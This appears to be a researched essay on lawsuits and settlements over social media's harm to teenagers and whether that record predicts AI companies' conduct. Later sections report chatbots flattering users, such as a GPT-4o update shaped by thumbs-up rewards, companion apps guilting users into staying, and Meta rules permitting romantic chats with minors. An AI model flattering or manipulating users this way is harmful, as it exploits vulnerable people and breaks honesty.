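Meta answered that prevalence and user surveys measure different things, and that it had used such surveys to design protections, including warnings to people about to post a hostile comment. Both measures are legitimate, but a parent deciding whether to let a child join would learn more from the survey. A New Mexico judge found in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) that Meta's reports did not adequately disclose the risks. The reports were also hard to find, because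 Meta's home page had no direct link to the section containing them.

Béjar testified in that case that Instagram connects people with whatever interests them, so if a user was interested in little girls, it would be "really good at connecting you with little girls". Meta's own tests supported him. In June 2019, its staff found that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who befriend children to abuse them, belonged to teenagers. In a 2020 internal chat, an employee blamed the "People You May Know" feature for 80% of the connections between adults and minors that broke Meta's rules.

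### When safety would have cost growth

Meta's researchers also studied what kept teenagers on its apps. In a May 2020 presentation, they explained that the part of the brain that handles judgment and foresight is still developing in teenagers, which makes them vulnerable to novelty and reward. A graphic in the presentation linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time spent. According to witnesses in New Mexico, an internal report had described autoplay, endless scrolling and low-value notifications as "addictive-like" as early as 2018. By August 2022, Meta's researchers estimated that 18.3% of teenagers who used Instagram in a given week showed signs of problematic use.

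Meta denies designing its apps to addict anyone. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, has distinguished problematic use from clinical addiction. The distinction matters medically, but a company can have a duty to act on either.

The clearest conflict between safety and growth concerned private accounts, which make it harder for strangers to contact teenagers and see their posts. According to the school districts' filing, Meta's researchers recommended in 2019 that teenagers' accounts be private by default. Its growth team estimated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million teenage users a year as a result. Meta made the change for new users under 16 in 2021 and began extending it to all teenagers in 2024. Meta says the filing relies on selective quotations and leaves out years of work on safety.

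In 2020, Zuckerberg overruled staff who wanted a permanent ban on filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. He said that people wanted the filters and that he had seen no data showing they were harmful. Meta kept a narrower ban on filters that openly promoted surgery.

Every company makes trade-offs of this kind. A carmaker, for example, could save lives by limiting its cars to 20 miles an hour. Zuckerberg's decision about filters was at least arguable, because the evidence was thin. The delay over private accounts is harder to defend, because staff had identified the danger and a remedy, and most teenagers waited five years for the remedy.

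Less evidence is available about other platforms, though documents in Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok suggest a similar pattern. TikTok found that a tool for limiting screen time reduced teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107. Its staff kept the tool and planned to judge it partly by whether it improved public trust in the company. TikTok accused Kentucky of quoting outdated documents out of context.

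### Suing over design instead of posts

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a US law from 1996, blocked most earlier lawsuits against platforms. A newspaper that prints a defamatory letter can be liable for it, but under Section 230 a court may not treat an online service as the "publisher or speaker" of what its users post. Parents whose daughter saw videos promoting starvation were therefore unlikely to win a lawsuit against the platform over those videos.

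Lawyers got around this by suing over the design of the companies' products. An important precedent involved a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed. Three young people died in a crash after their car reached more than 100 miles an hour, and the parents of two of them argued that the filter encouraged reckless driving. In 2021 a federal appeals court let the case proceed because Snap had designed the filter itself and could have changed it without removing anyone's posts.

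The same reasoning applies to failure-to-warn claims. If a company knows that its app can cause compulsive use, it can tell parents without deleting any videos. Claims about misleading statements are even simpler, because they concern what the company itself said.

The hardest cases involve features that determine how people see posts, such as endless feeds and recommendation algorithms. The platforms argue that arranging posts is part of publishing them, and that nobody would scroll compulsively without the content. The plaintiffs reply that the same videos would do less harm if the feed had an end and the app didn't send notifications late at night.

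Judges have differed on which claims can proceed. In 2023, federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed claims about weak age checks and parental controls but barred some about endless feeds and recommendations. She did let plaintiffs argue that the companies should have warned users about the risk of addiction. Los Angeles judge Carolyn Kuhl let negligence claims proceed on the theory that addictive features could cause harm regardless of which posts a user saw. Higher courts could still reject this theory, which would undermine many pending cases.

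### New Mexico

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023. In the first of the case's two stages, a jury considered whether Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law by misleading people about the safety of its platforms. The judge told jurors to count the people under 18 who used the platforms because Meta had not properly informed them of the risks, or who would not have used them had they known. On 24 March 2026, the jury found 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, for a total of $375 million. The state had sought about $2.1 billion, according to Fox Business' *Meta ordered to pay $375M after jury finds platform enabled child predators*.

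In the second stage, which had no jury, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled on 6 August that Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with the health or safety of the community. The traditional example is a factory that pollutes a river. He ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares this sum to money for cleaning up pollution, whereas the $375 million punishes past conduct.

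Biedscheid also ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram over five years, including a limit of 90 hours a month (about three hours a day) for users under 18, warnings on the platforms, and safeguards for AI chatbots. According to Fox Business' *New Mexico court orders Meta to pay $567M, overhaul teen protections*, Meta must also improve its reviews of child sexual abuse reports. A police commander had testified that officers needed a warrant to read about 75% of Meta's reports for New Mexico because nobody at Meta had looked at them first.

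The changes apply only to children in New Mexico and have no start date, according to Education Week (2026). Meta said it would appeal. It also said that it works hard to keep people safe and has been open about how difficult it is to find and remove dangerous users.

Biedscheid also found that Meta's platforms help people keep in touch with family, find communities and run small businesses. He found that TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat and X share responsibility for the harm, and that Snapchat is the main platform criminals use for sexual extortion. He required Meta to remedy only its own contribution to the nuisance.

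### Los Angeles

The day after the first New Mexico verdict, a Los Angeles jury decided a personal injury case, the first to reach trial out of thousands. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., began using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. She blamed them for depression, anxiety and distress about her body. TikTok and Snap settled with her before trial.

Meta argued that the plaintiff's problems came from a troubled home life. Google argued that YouTube is a streaming service more like television than social media. The jury found, by 10 votes to 2, that both companies had been negligent and had failed to warn of the danger. In a California civil case, nine of the 12 jurors are enough to reach a verdict.

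The jury awarded $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. In June, Kuhl refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Both companies appealed in July, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports.

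### The settlement with the states

Dozens of states sued Meta in 2023, accusing it of designing addictive features, misleading the public about them and illegally collecting data on children under 13. The trial for four of the states began in Oakland, California, on 18 August 2026. Eight days later, before Zuckerberg was due to testify, Meta agreed to settle with nearly all the states.

News reports gave different totals, partly because some of the money is conditional. Meta will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, plus $5 billion if other large platforms adopt similar safety measures, according to MLex (2026). Together, these amounts match the $17.1 billion maximum in the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). Meta's higher figure of about $18 billion apparently includes Texas (PBS News, *Meta reaches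 $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026).

Texas also accounts for the difference between reports of 47 and 48 states. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists 51 attorneys general, who represent 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories, but not Florida, New Mexico or Texas. Reports of 48 states leave out only New Mexico, which had already won its own case, and Florida, whose attorney general thought the terms too weak, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026).

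The main changes for users under 18 are these:

- **Time limits.** Instagram and Facebook will stop after two hours a day and between midnight and 6am unless a parent lifts the limits. If other platforms accept similar terms, the daily limit will fall to one hour and the night block will run from 10pm to 7am.
- **Notifications.** Meta will block them by default overnight and during school hours.
- **Appearance and popularity.** Meta will hide the number of likes and ban the cosmetic surgery filters that Zuckerberg had decided to keep.
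- **Feeds and reports.** Teenagers will be able to choose a feed that is not personalised, and Meta must answer 90% of their reports of harmful content within six hours.

An independent auditor will monitor compliance. The limits also depend on Meta knowing who is under 18, so it must check ages more thoroughly.

The terms that the California attorney general announced needed a court's approval and include no admission of wrongdoing. WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* reports that Meta has denied the states' allegations. Its chief legal officer, C. J. Mahoney, called the framework groundbreaking but said its success depended on other platforms doing the same. Meta has a commercial interest in that, because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. But his point is also fair, since moving teenagers from one app to another would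 do little for their sleep.

### School districts and later cases

The settlement ended the states' consumer protection and children's privacy claims, but not claims by injured individuals or school districts, according to the trade publication PPC Land. School districts want the platforms to pay for the counselling, discipline and lost teaching time that they blame on social media. Claims Journal reported in *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) that the first district chosen for trial settled with all the companies.

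Courts choose a few early cases, called bellwethers, to help both sides estimate what the rest may be worth. After K.G.M.'s victory, the next two teenagers chosen in Los Angeles settled or dropped their claims. Another trial, with two plaintiffs, was due in late October, but TikTok and YouTube had already settled with both, Meta settled just before and during jury selection, and Snap settled by 2 November, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. With one individual verdict for thousands of claims, the bellwethers have therefore given less guidance than expected.

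New Mexico also won a much larger penalty in a separate privacy case. In September, a jury found that Facebook had misled people about how it protected their data and dealt with harmful content. The case arose from the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. The jury counted more than 43 million violations, about 20 for each resident of the state. At $5,000 each, the total came to $219.5 billion, according to *Meta ordered to pay $25 billion penalty in New Mexico* (Vanian, 2026). In October, Judge Francis Mathew ordered a final penalty of $25 billion. Meta is confident it will win on appeal.

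### What a verdict proves

The Los Angeles jury had to decide whether the companies' negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. Under California law, a substantial factor must be more than trivial but need not be the main cause. The standard of proof was the balance of probabilities, so jurors had to find it only slightly more likely than not that the negligence was a substantial factor.

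Such a verdict does not measure the effect on teenagers in general. If Instagram harmed one girl and helped another equally, its average effect on the two would be zero, but the first could still deserve compensation. The verdict is also weak evidence of how common such injuries are, especially since lawyers and judges choose bellwether cases for their usefulness, not at random.

The verdict is stronger evidence about the companies' conduct. To award punitive damages in California, jurors must find malice, oppression or fraud by "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the one for negligence. The jurors in this case saw internal documents and heard witnesses for both sides, so they had a better view of what the companies knew than most outsiders have. But they were lay people judging one dispute, and two of them disagreed with the rest about liability.

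Biedscheid's ruling in New Mexico does concern a whole population. He found that Meta's platforms were a significant contributing cause of the state's youth mental health crisis. He cited Zachary Ward, an expert witness for the state, who estimated that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. Ward estimated that this group made up 21% of the young people with a mental health problem, which implies that nearly half of the age group had one (10% ÷ 21% = 48%).

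Ward's estimate relied on a 2023 survey of New Mexico pupils, adjusted for the other influences the survey recorded, and on a review of published studies. A one-off survey cannot show whether heavy use or depression came first. Ward also estimated the effect of all social media, not just Meta's platforms. The judge's conclusion may be right, but it does not settle the scientific dispute over average effects, and appeals courts have not yet reviewed it.

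Settlements prove less than verdicts because a company, whether or not it is guilty, may pay to avoid the risk of a huge award or to keep its executives from testifying.

### Whether the penalties are large enough to deter

Meta reported revenue of $201 billion and a net profit of about $60.5 billion for 2025, which is $166 million in profit a day. The table shows how long Meta would take to earn each sum at that rate.

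| Penalty or settlement | Amount | Time for Meta to earn it as profit |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles verdict, Meta's share | $4.2 million | 37 minutes |
| New Mexico child safety case | $942 million | 6 days |
| States' settlement, minimum | $12.1 billion | 73 days |
| States' settlement, maximum | $17.1 billion | 103 days |
| New Mexico privacy case | $25 billion | 151 days |

Ortutay (2026), in *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*, calls the settlement a fraction of Meta's 2025 revenue. The maximum of $17 billion is about 8.5% of that revenue, but Meta will pay over ten years. Equal payments would be $1.2–1.7 billion a year, or 0.6–0.9% of Meta's 2025 revenue and 2–3% of its profit. Investors also reacted little to the earlier New Mexico ruling, with Meta's shares falling less than half a percent in after-hours trading that day, according to Fortune (2026).

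Total profit is a poor test of deterrence, however, because most of it is unrelated to teenagers. A penalty deters when it costs more than the company expects to gain from the conduct. Amanda Raffoul and colleagues at Harvard estimated that Instagram earned about $4.8 billion from American users under 18 in 2022. The annual cost of the settlement is between a quarter and just over a third of that. Since the disputed features brought in only part of this revenue, the settlement may offset a much larger share of the gain than it appears to in the table.

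A company deciding whether to delay a safety measure also has to consider the chance that it won't be penalized. Suppose the delay earns $1 billion a year for five years, with a 50% chance of a $4 billion penalty afterwards. The company gains $5 billion against an expected penalty of $2 billion, so the delay is profitable. At the same odds, the penalty would have to exceed $10 billion to make the delay unprofitable.

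The required design changes may deter companies more than the money does. Meta's researchers linked fewer notifications to less time spent, and users who spend less time see fewer advertisements. A company that expects courts to remove a profitable feature has less reason to build its business around that feature. The remaining lawsuits add to the deterrent. If 3,000 plaintiffs each won what K.G.M. won from Meta, Meta would owe them $12.6 billion, although most will probably settle for less or drop their claims.

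The $25 billion privacy penalty would be the hardest for Meta to treat as a routine expense. Interest accrues at 15%, or $3.75 billion, a year, more than twice the highest average annual cost of the states' settlement. But the penalty is for statements about privacy from years ago, and an appeals court may reduce or overturn it.

The same sum also deters some companies much more than others. Snap earned about $6 billion in revenue in 2025 and lost money, so a $17.1 billion settlement would probably have bankrupted it. Meta can pay that amount over ten years and still spend more than $100 billion on data centres and other investments in the first year.

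## Whether the social media record predicts how AI companies will behave

The platforms' record counts against AI companies only by analogy. Written out as an argument, the analogy has three premises:

1. Social media platforms had certain features.
2. Those features caused the harm to young people.
3. AI companies and their products share those features.

The conclusion that AI products are likely to cause harms like those of social media depends mainly on the premise that the features the companies share caused those harms. A whale is shaped like a shark but has no gills. Similarly, an AI company could resemble Meta in size, wealth and data and still do teenagers little harm, if something else caused the harm from social media.

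The internal documents and court findings on the platforms mostly concern engagement-based design, or building a product to maximise the time and attention people give it. The analogy is therefore strongest where AI companies have reason to design their products this way.

### From Senate speeches to lawsuits

American politicians were comparing AI to social media within six months of ChatGPT's release. "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media," Senator Richard Blumenthal said, opening a hearing on 16 May 2023, and he added that it now had to act on AI before the risks became real. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, *Oversight of A.I* (2024), records that he counted Section 230 among the mistakes Congress should not repeat. Gizmodo's *Congress Tries to Avoid a Repeat of Failing to Regulate Social Media* reported that Senator Cory Booker criticised his colleagues on the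 same grounds. In September, Blumenthal warned that AI would be "even more difficult to contain than social media" once it got loose (*Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*).

Blumenthal's complaint was about Congress, and a slow legislature can make any new industry more dangerous, whether or not that industry resembles social media. In *To Move Forward with AI*, Carlton and Neikrie (2023) also pointed out that many of the companies behind social media were among the leaders in AI, with the same profit motive and the same slow regulators. Carlton and Neikrie both worked for groups that campaign for social media reform.

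Congress has been slow to regulate AI too. In December 2025, Scientific American reported that senators were proposing to ban AI companions for minors. These are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Congress was still developing its AI bills the following July. California moved faster, passing a law in 2025 that requires companies offering companion chatbots to have a plan for responding to suicidal users and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine.

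A comparison between AI and social media that began as a line in a senator's speech had become a legal strategy by October 2026, when eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that many of their claims resemble those Meta had settled in August.

### Five attributes, checked against the products of 2026

Sanders and Schneier made the comparison in most detail in *Let's Not Make the Same Mistakes with AI*, published on Schneier on Security in March 2024. They argued that social media had harmed society through advertising, surveillance, virality, lock-in and monopolisation, and that AI has all five attributes. They thought each could do good or harm depending on who controlled it.

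**Advertising** matters most for teenagers, because a company that sells advertisements earns more when people stay longer. Sanders and Schneier expected advertisements inside conversations to be worse than banners beside search results, because users could not tell an honest recommendation from a paid one. Meta and OpenAI have since linked advertising to their chatbots. But OpenAI promises to keep advertisers out of its answers, so hidden paid recommendations remain a prediction.

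**Surveillance** carries over to AI at least as well. The 2024 essay cites a Consumer Reports analysis that found more than 2,200 companies tracking each Facebook user's activity on Facebook's behalf. A chatbot company has little need for such tracking, because people tell the chatbot about their lives directly. But surveillance mainly harms privacy. It is linked to depression only indirectly, through feeds that use personal data to keep people scrolling.

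**Virality** is the poorest match. A conversation with a chatbot has no likes or audience, and it doesn't lead students to envy their classmates, which researchers who studied Facebook's arrival at colleges thought was part of the damage. Sanders and Schneier were mostly worried that AI would flood existing platforms with fake people and false stories, and they mention a network of more than 1,100 Twitter accounts that appeared to be using ChatGPT. That would make social media worse, but it wouldn't make chatbots more like social media. The feeds of AI-generated video that OpenAI and Meta launched in September 2025 are a closer parallel.

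The essay predicted two forms of lock-in: the effort of teaching a new assistant, which import tools can reduce, and affection for the old one, which no tool can transfer. When OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in August 2025 with one that did better on most tests, users who had grown fond of GPT-4o protested so loudly that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

AI companies partly match the social media record on **monopolisation**. Sanders and Schneier use the writer Cory Doctorow's account, in which a platform first treats its users well, then exploits them for the benefit of advertisers, and finally exploits the advertisers too. They feared that OpenAI was starting to follow this pattern but did not think it was bound to become another Meta. So far, three or four AI companies have kept overtaking each other.

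Sanders and Schneier (2025) returned to the comparison that December in *Like Social Media, AI Requires Difficult Choices*. They recalled that Facebook opened to the public in 2006 as a free service that made money only from people's attention and data, and wrote that AI companies have "every incentive to follow the same path". That is too strong for a company that sells mainly to businesses, but it is fair for free chatbots that carry advertisements.

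### How young people use chatbots

Most American teenagers who use chatbots use them for practical things. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,458 teenagers in autumn 2025 and found that 57% had used a chatbot to look for information and 54% for schoolwork, but only 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Engadget's *Nearly one-third of teens use AI chatbots daily* reported that chatbots had not come close to replacing social media in teenagers' lives.

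The more alarming figure often cited in this debate, that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion, includes anyone who had tried one once. It comes from a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, reported in Spark & Stitch Institute's *New Data Reveals How and Why Teens Are Turning to AI Companions*. In the same survey, 12% of teenagers used companions for emotional or mental health support, according to CSBA's *Report explains how and why teens are using AI companions*. Two surveys with different questions both found 12%, so that figure is probably the better guide to serious emotional use in 2025.

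The share may have grown since. Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) surveyed 1,204 children aged 9 to 17 in March 2026. Of those who used AI, 37% had discussed their feelings or personal problems with it, which is about a third of all the children surveyed. This question is broader than one about emotional support, so the wording may explain some of the difference.

Only 5% of children said they would turn to a chatbot before a person to talk about their feelings, but the figure was 16% among the less happy children and 2% among the happiest. Among daily users, 54% felt lonely at least some of the time, compared with 33% of children who used AI less than once a month or never. Common Sense Media says a single survey cannot show whether AI makes children lonely or lonely children turn to AI. Researchers studying social media were stuck on the same problem for more than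 a decade.

The survey also found early signs of dependence. One in five children who used AI said a month without it would be hard, rising to 42% among daily users. This partly reflects ordinary usefulness, since a child who relies on a calculator would also miss it.

### The lawsuits and inquiries

According to *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), an app maker's compilation of court records, no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury by 25 October 2026. Megan Garcia's case came closest. She sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in October 2024, alleging that Character.AI's companion app had caused her 14-year-old son's suicide.

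The defendants argued that the First Amendment barred her claims and that the app was not legally a "product." In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go forward. She treated the app as a product where the complaint concerned design defects, such as a lack of age checks, and said she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech.

The ruling resembles the decisions that let people sue platforms over their design. But a chatbot company may be in a weaker position than a platform, because its own model writes the words, whereas Instagram can say that a user wrote the post. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have already refused to apply Section 230 to chatbots. Garcia's case did not settle whether Section 230 applies, because the main arguments were about speech and product law.

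The parties settled in principle in January 2026. In October, Garcia and the families in three other cases permanently ended their suits, on terms that are not in the court record. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy the same month, so the company that faced the most serious accusations may not survive long enough for anyone to test them.

OpenAI faces many more claims. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued it in August 2025, and the company denies responsibility. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* (2026) describes another mother's claim that the chatbot's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), a group that represents plaintiffs, announced further suits in October, including one concerning a 15-year-old. A coordinated proceeding in California now covers many of these cases.

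The states rely mainly on consumer protection law. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June, and a federal judge sent the case back to state court in September (Dickerson 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The eight states that followed accuse OpenAI of claiming its products were safe when they were not, and of collecting children's data without proper consent. They also say it used flattery and imitated human emotion to make people dependent. Bernard and Hendrix think this last claim strongly resembles those in the cases against social media. No judge has ruled on any of these claims.

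Deaths after conversations with a chatbot do not by themselves show that the chatbot caused them. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people. In a group that large, some would die even if ChatGPT helped far more people than it hurt. Transcripts can still show that a product responded badly to a particular child, and negligence cases depend on that kind of evidence.

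Federal regulators have mostly sought information rather than taken enforcement action. One exception was in January 2025, when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) referred a complaint against Snap to the Justice Department over alleged harm to young users from its My AI chatbot. In September 2025 the FTC (2025) ordered seven companies to explain how they test their chatbots, limit children's use and make money from engagement, as part of a study with no specific law enforcement purpose. Five of the seven (Alphabet, Instagram, Meta, Snap and xAI) ran a social media or video platform or belonged to a group that did. For these five, the platforms' record is direct evidence about the same management.

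A year later, the FTC went further and opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and others over possible harm to consumers (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). The news came one day after technology leaders signed the White House accord on policing themselves (Ruberry, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*, 2026).

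### When people prefer the riskier version

Meta's chatbots are the closest repeat of the social media story. In August 2025, Reuters published extracts from more than 200 pages of internal rules for them, under which it was "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules. Meta confirmed the document was genuine, called the passages an error and removed them after Reuters asked about them. It later said parents would be able to stop teenagers from chatting with its AI characters, Egypt Independent reported.

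Documents from New Mexico's lawsuit make it less likely that Meta made an innocent mistake. Reuters reported that Meta's safety staff had objected in early 2024 to AI companions that could hold romantic conversations with minors, and the state says Zuckerberg approved minors' access to them anyway. Meta accused the state of selecting documents to mislead. The dispute closely resembles the ones over private accounts and cosmetic surgery filters.

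OpenAI's trouble with flattery was different, because the company seems to have caused it unintentionally. On 25 April 2025, it released an update to GPT-4o that praised bad ideas and encouraged users' anger and doubts. Developers train chatbots partly by rewarding them for answers that people like. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, and later concluded that this had weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

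OpenAI released the update because the automatic tests looked good and the users who tried it liked it, even though a few expert testers felt that something was off. It began withdrawing the update three days later. A social media company makes the same mistake when it keeps whatever raises time on the app. Both companies measure what people choose in the moment, but not how it affects them.

Some companion apps go beyond flattery to keep users talking. Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School examined 1,200 conversations in which users of six popular apps said goodbye. In about two out of five, the chatbot tried to keep the person from leaving by making them feel guilty, dropping a tempting hint or using some other tactic. In experiments with American adults, such replies increased the number of messages people sent after saying goodbye by up to 14 times. One of the six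 apps, which presents itself as a wellbeing service, used none of these tactics, so they are a choice, not inherent in chatbots.

### Experiments on chatbots and wellbeing

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published the best-known trial in March 2025. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks, and randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups. Each group had one kind of chatbot (text, neutral voice or expressive voice) and one kind of conversation (personal, impersonal or anything the user liked).

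The kind of chatbot made only a modest difference. Voice at first seemed better than text for loneliness and emotional dependence, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones but tended to make them less dependent. People who used ChatGPT more were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with others, which was the result that made headlines.

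That result does not establish that heavy use made people lonelier, because the researchers randomised the type of chatbot but let people decide how long to use it. Loneliness may have caused the heavy use. Everyone in the study also had a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether having one is better or worse than having none.

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano assigned 183 people either to talk to the companion app Replika for ten minutes a day or to play word games. After three weeks, they found no significant effect on social health. A trial of this size could easily miss an effect as small as those in the big Facebook experiments.

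Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues ran a larger study, with about 3,500 people, of the feature that critics worry about most, a model's tendency to seek a relationship with the user. They adjusted a model internally to make this tendency stronger or weaker. Over four weeks, people came to enjoy the relationship-seeking versions less, yet they grew more attached and wanted more of the model's company, which is close to what people mean by compulsive use. A month of conversation brought no measurable benefit to their psychological or social health.

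A chatbot can also help. Researchers at Dartmouth gave 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders access to Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had built, while 104 others waited. After four weeks, depressive symptoms among users with depression had fallen by about half on average, clearly more than in the waiting group. Clinicians supervised the conversations, and the chatbot had no advertisers or shareholders.

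All four studies involved adults and lasted about a month or less. They suggest that design matters a lot and that average effects are small or uncertain. Social media research was at roughly the same point after its first experiments. Nobody has yet run a good trial of ordinary chatbots on 14-year-olds.

### Where the comparison weakens

The biggest difference between social media and AI companies is how they earn money. Meta gets about 98% of its revenue from advertising, while Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses and OpenAI has relied heavily on subscriptions. A law firm that pays for Claude wants its lawyers to finish checking a contract quickly. But only about one in 20 ChatGPT users was paying in late 2025, and OpenAI has to fund the answers it gives everyone else. Advertising is the obvious way to do that.

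AI chatbots also have weaker network effects than social media. Students stay on social apps they wish nobody had because their peers use them, but they have little such reason to keep using a homework assistant. A lonely child with an AI companion is in a different position, because the chatbot itself may be the child's friend.

Chatbots are also more clearly useful than social media. About a quarter of the teenagers in the survey by McClain and colleagues called them extremely or very helpful for schoolwork, and only 3% said they were of little or no help. Their usefulness makes a ban harder to justify, but it also gives them a route to children through schools that Instagram never had. In the Common Sense Media survey, 44% of children who used AI did so on a school computer or tablet.

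Finally, legal action over AI has come sooner than it did over social media. Facebook had been open to the public for 17 years when dozens of states sued Meta. Florida sued OpenAI about three and a half years after ChatGPT appeared, and the New Mexico order against Meta already includes safeguards for chatbots. This is largely because lawyers and officials could reuse arguments they had spent a decade developing against social media companies. The experience with social media has put people on guard, which makes a repeat less likely.

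### Whether concentration or competition did the harm

The platforms' worst features (endless feeds, night-time notifications, autoplay) are ways of winning attention from rivals, and a company with no rivals has less need of them. The platforms' record therefore supports the fear of concentrated AI less than it first appears to, because that fear is about harm caused by concentration.

Suppose one company has a monopoly on chatbots and sells them only by subscription. A 14-year-old's parents pay $20 a month, and each hour she spends chatting costs the company 10 cents in computing. The company makes $19 if she uses it for 10 hours a month but only $10 if she uses it for 100, so it has a financial incentive to limit her use.

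Suppose five companies offer free chatbots with advertisements, and each hour of use brings a company 30 cents in revenue and costs it 10 cents. A company makes a profit of $2 a month from a user who spends 10 hours with its chatbot and $20 from one who spends 100. It also knows that a user who gets bored can switch to one of the other four.

The five rivals also find it harder to behave well. Suppose each earns $100 million a year from teenagers and would lose $10 million of it if all five switched off their chatbots at midnight. A company that did so alone might lose $30 million, because some teenagers would move permanently to a chatbot that stayed on. Managers willing to give up $10 million for children's sleep may not give up $30 million. Meta's settlement with the states reflects this problem, since its strictest time limits apply only if other platforms accept similar terms.

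The 14-year-old is probably safer with the monopoly, at least from compulsive use. But it will overcharge her parents, and it may be slow to fix a dangerous fault, which will expose every child in the country at once. A monopolist also profits when a child grows attached to its product, because her parents are less likely to cancel if cancelling would upset her. If attachment cuts monthly cancellations from 10% to 5%, the average customer stays for 20 months instead of 10.

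The two cases differ in both the number of companies and how they earn money, so it helps to change one at a time. A monopoly that sold advertisements would still make ten times as much from the 100 hours, and the girl would have no competitor to switch to. Five companies that sold subscriptions would have no reason to want her to spend more hours, though they might compete to make the chatbot she could not bear to lose. They might also compete for her parents' trust, if parents could tell which chatbots were safe. On these assumptions, the source of revenue matters more than the number of companies.

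The history fits this reasoning fairly well. Meta rebuilt much of Instagram around short videos because TikTok was taking its users' time. In November 2025, federal judge James Boasberg rejected the FTC's claim that Meta held a monopoly in social networking, largely because TikTok and YouTube compete with it. The judge in New Mexico found that several rival platforms shared the blame for the harm to teenagers.

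Chatbots provide similar evidence. Character.AI never dominated a market, but investors valued it at more than a billion dollars in 2023, when it had no revenue, and its founders left for Google in a $2.7 billion deal in 2024 (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*). The New York Times reported that in October 2025, after OpenAI had made ChatGPT safer, the head of the product warned staff in a memo that they faced the greatest competitive pressure they ever had. The memo set a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

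There is also a serious case that market dominance contributed to social media's harms. The legal scholar Dina Srinivasan has argued that Facebook promised strong privacy while it competed with Myspace, then tracked people much more aggressively once its rivals had faded. Facebook also bought Instagram in 2012, so nobody knows whether an independent Instagram would have tried to win over parents with a gentler product. A dominant company's profits also let it pay for years of litigation and treat most penalties as a routine expense.

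Srinivasan's example concerns privacy, however, which users could compare before they signed up. Compulsive use is harder to foresee, and the product that causes it often looks like the better one. Competition for attention probably caused most of the harm to teenagers, while concentration made it easier for Meta to withstand the consequences. If so, breaking up AI companies would do little for the 14-year-old unless something also changed what the companies compete for.

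### How companies respond when the public finds out

The platforms' record is better evidence about how companies react to pressure than about how powerful they will become. AI companies have often acted faster than Meta did over private accounts, but usually after somebody outside had noticed the problem:

| Company | What became public | What the company changed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
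| Instagram | Frances Haugen's documents, September 2021 | Private accounts for all teenagers, from September 2024 | 3 years |
| Character.AI | First lawsuit over a death, October 2024 | No open-ended chat for under-18s, November 2025 | 13 months |
| OpenAI | Flattering version of GPT-4o, April 2025 | Withdrew it | 3 days |
| OpenAI | Lawsuit over Adam Raine's death, August 2025 | Parental controls, September 2025 | 5 weeks |
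| Meta | Reuters' questions about its chatbot rules, August 2025 | Deleted the passages | Within the month |

Some of these changes were harder to make than others. A company loses nothing by deleting a paragraph, and withdrawing an update is much easier than giving up millions of teenage users. Character.AI's decision is the most impressive, because teenagers were among its keenest customers, but it came only after a year of lawsuits. These dates don't show whether the changes made children safer.

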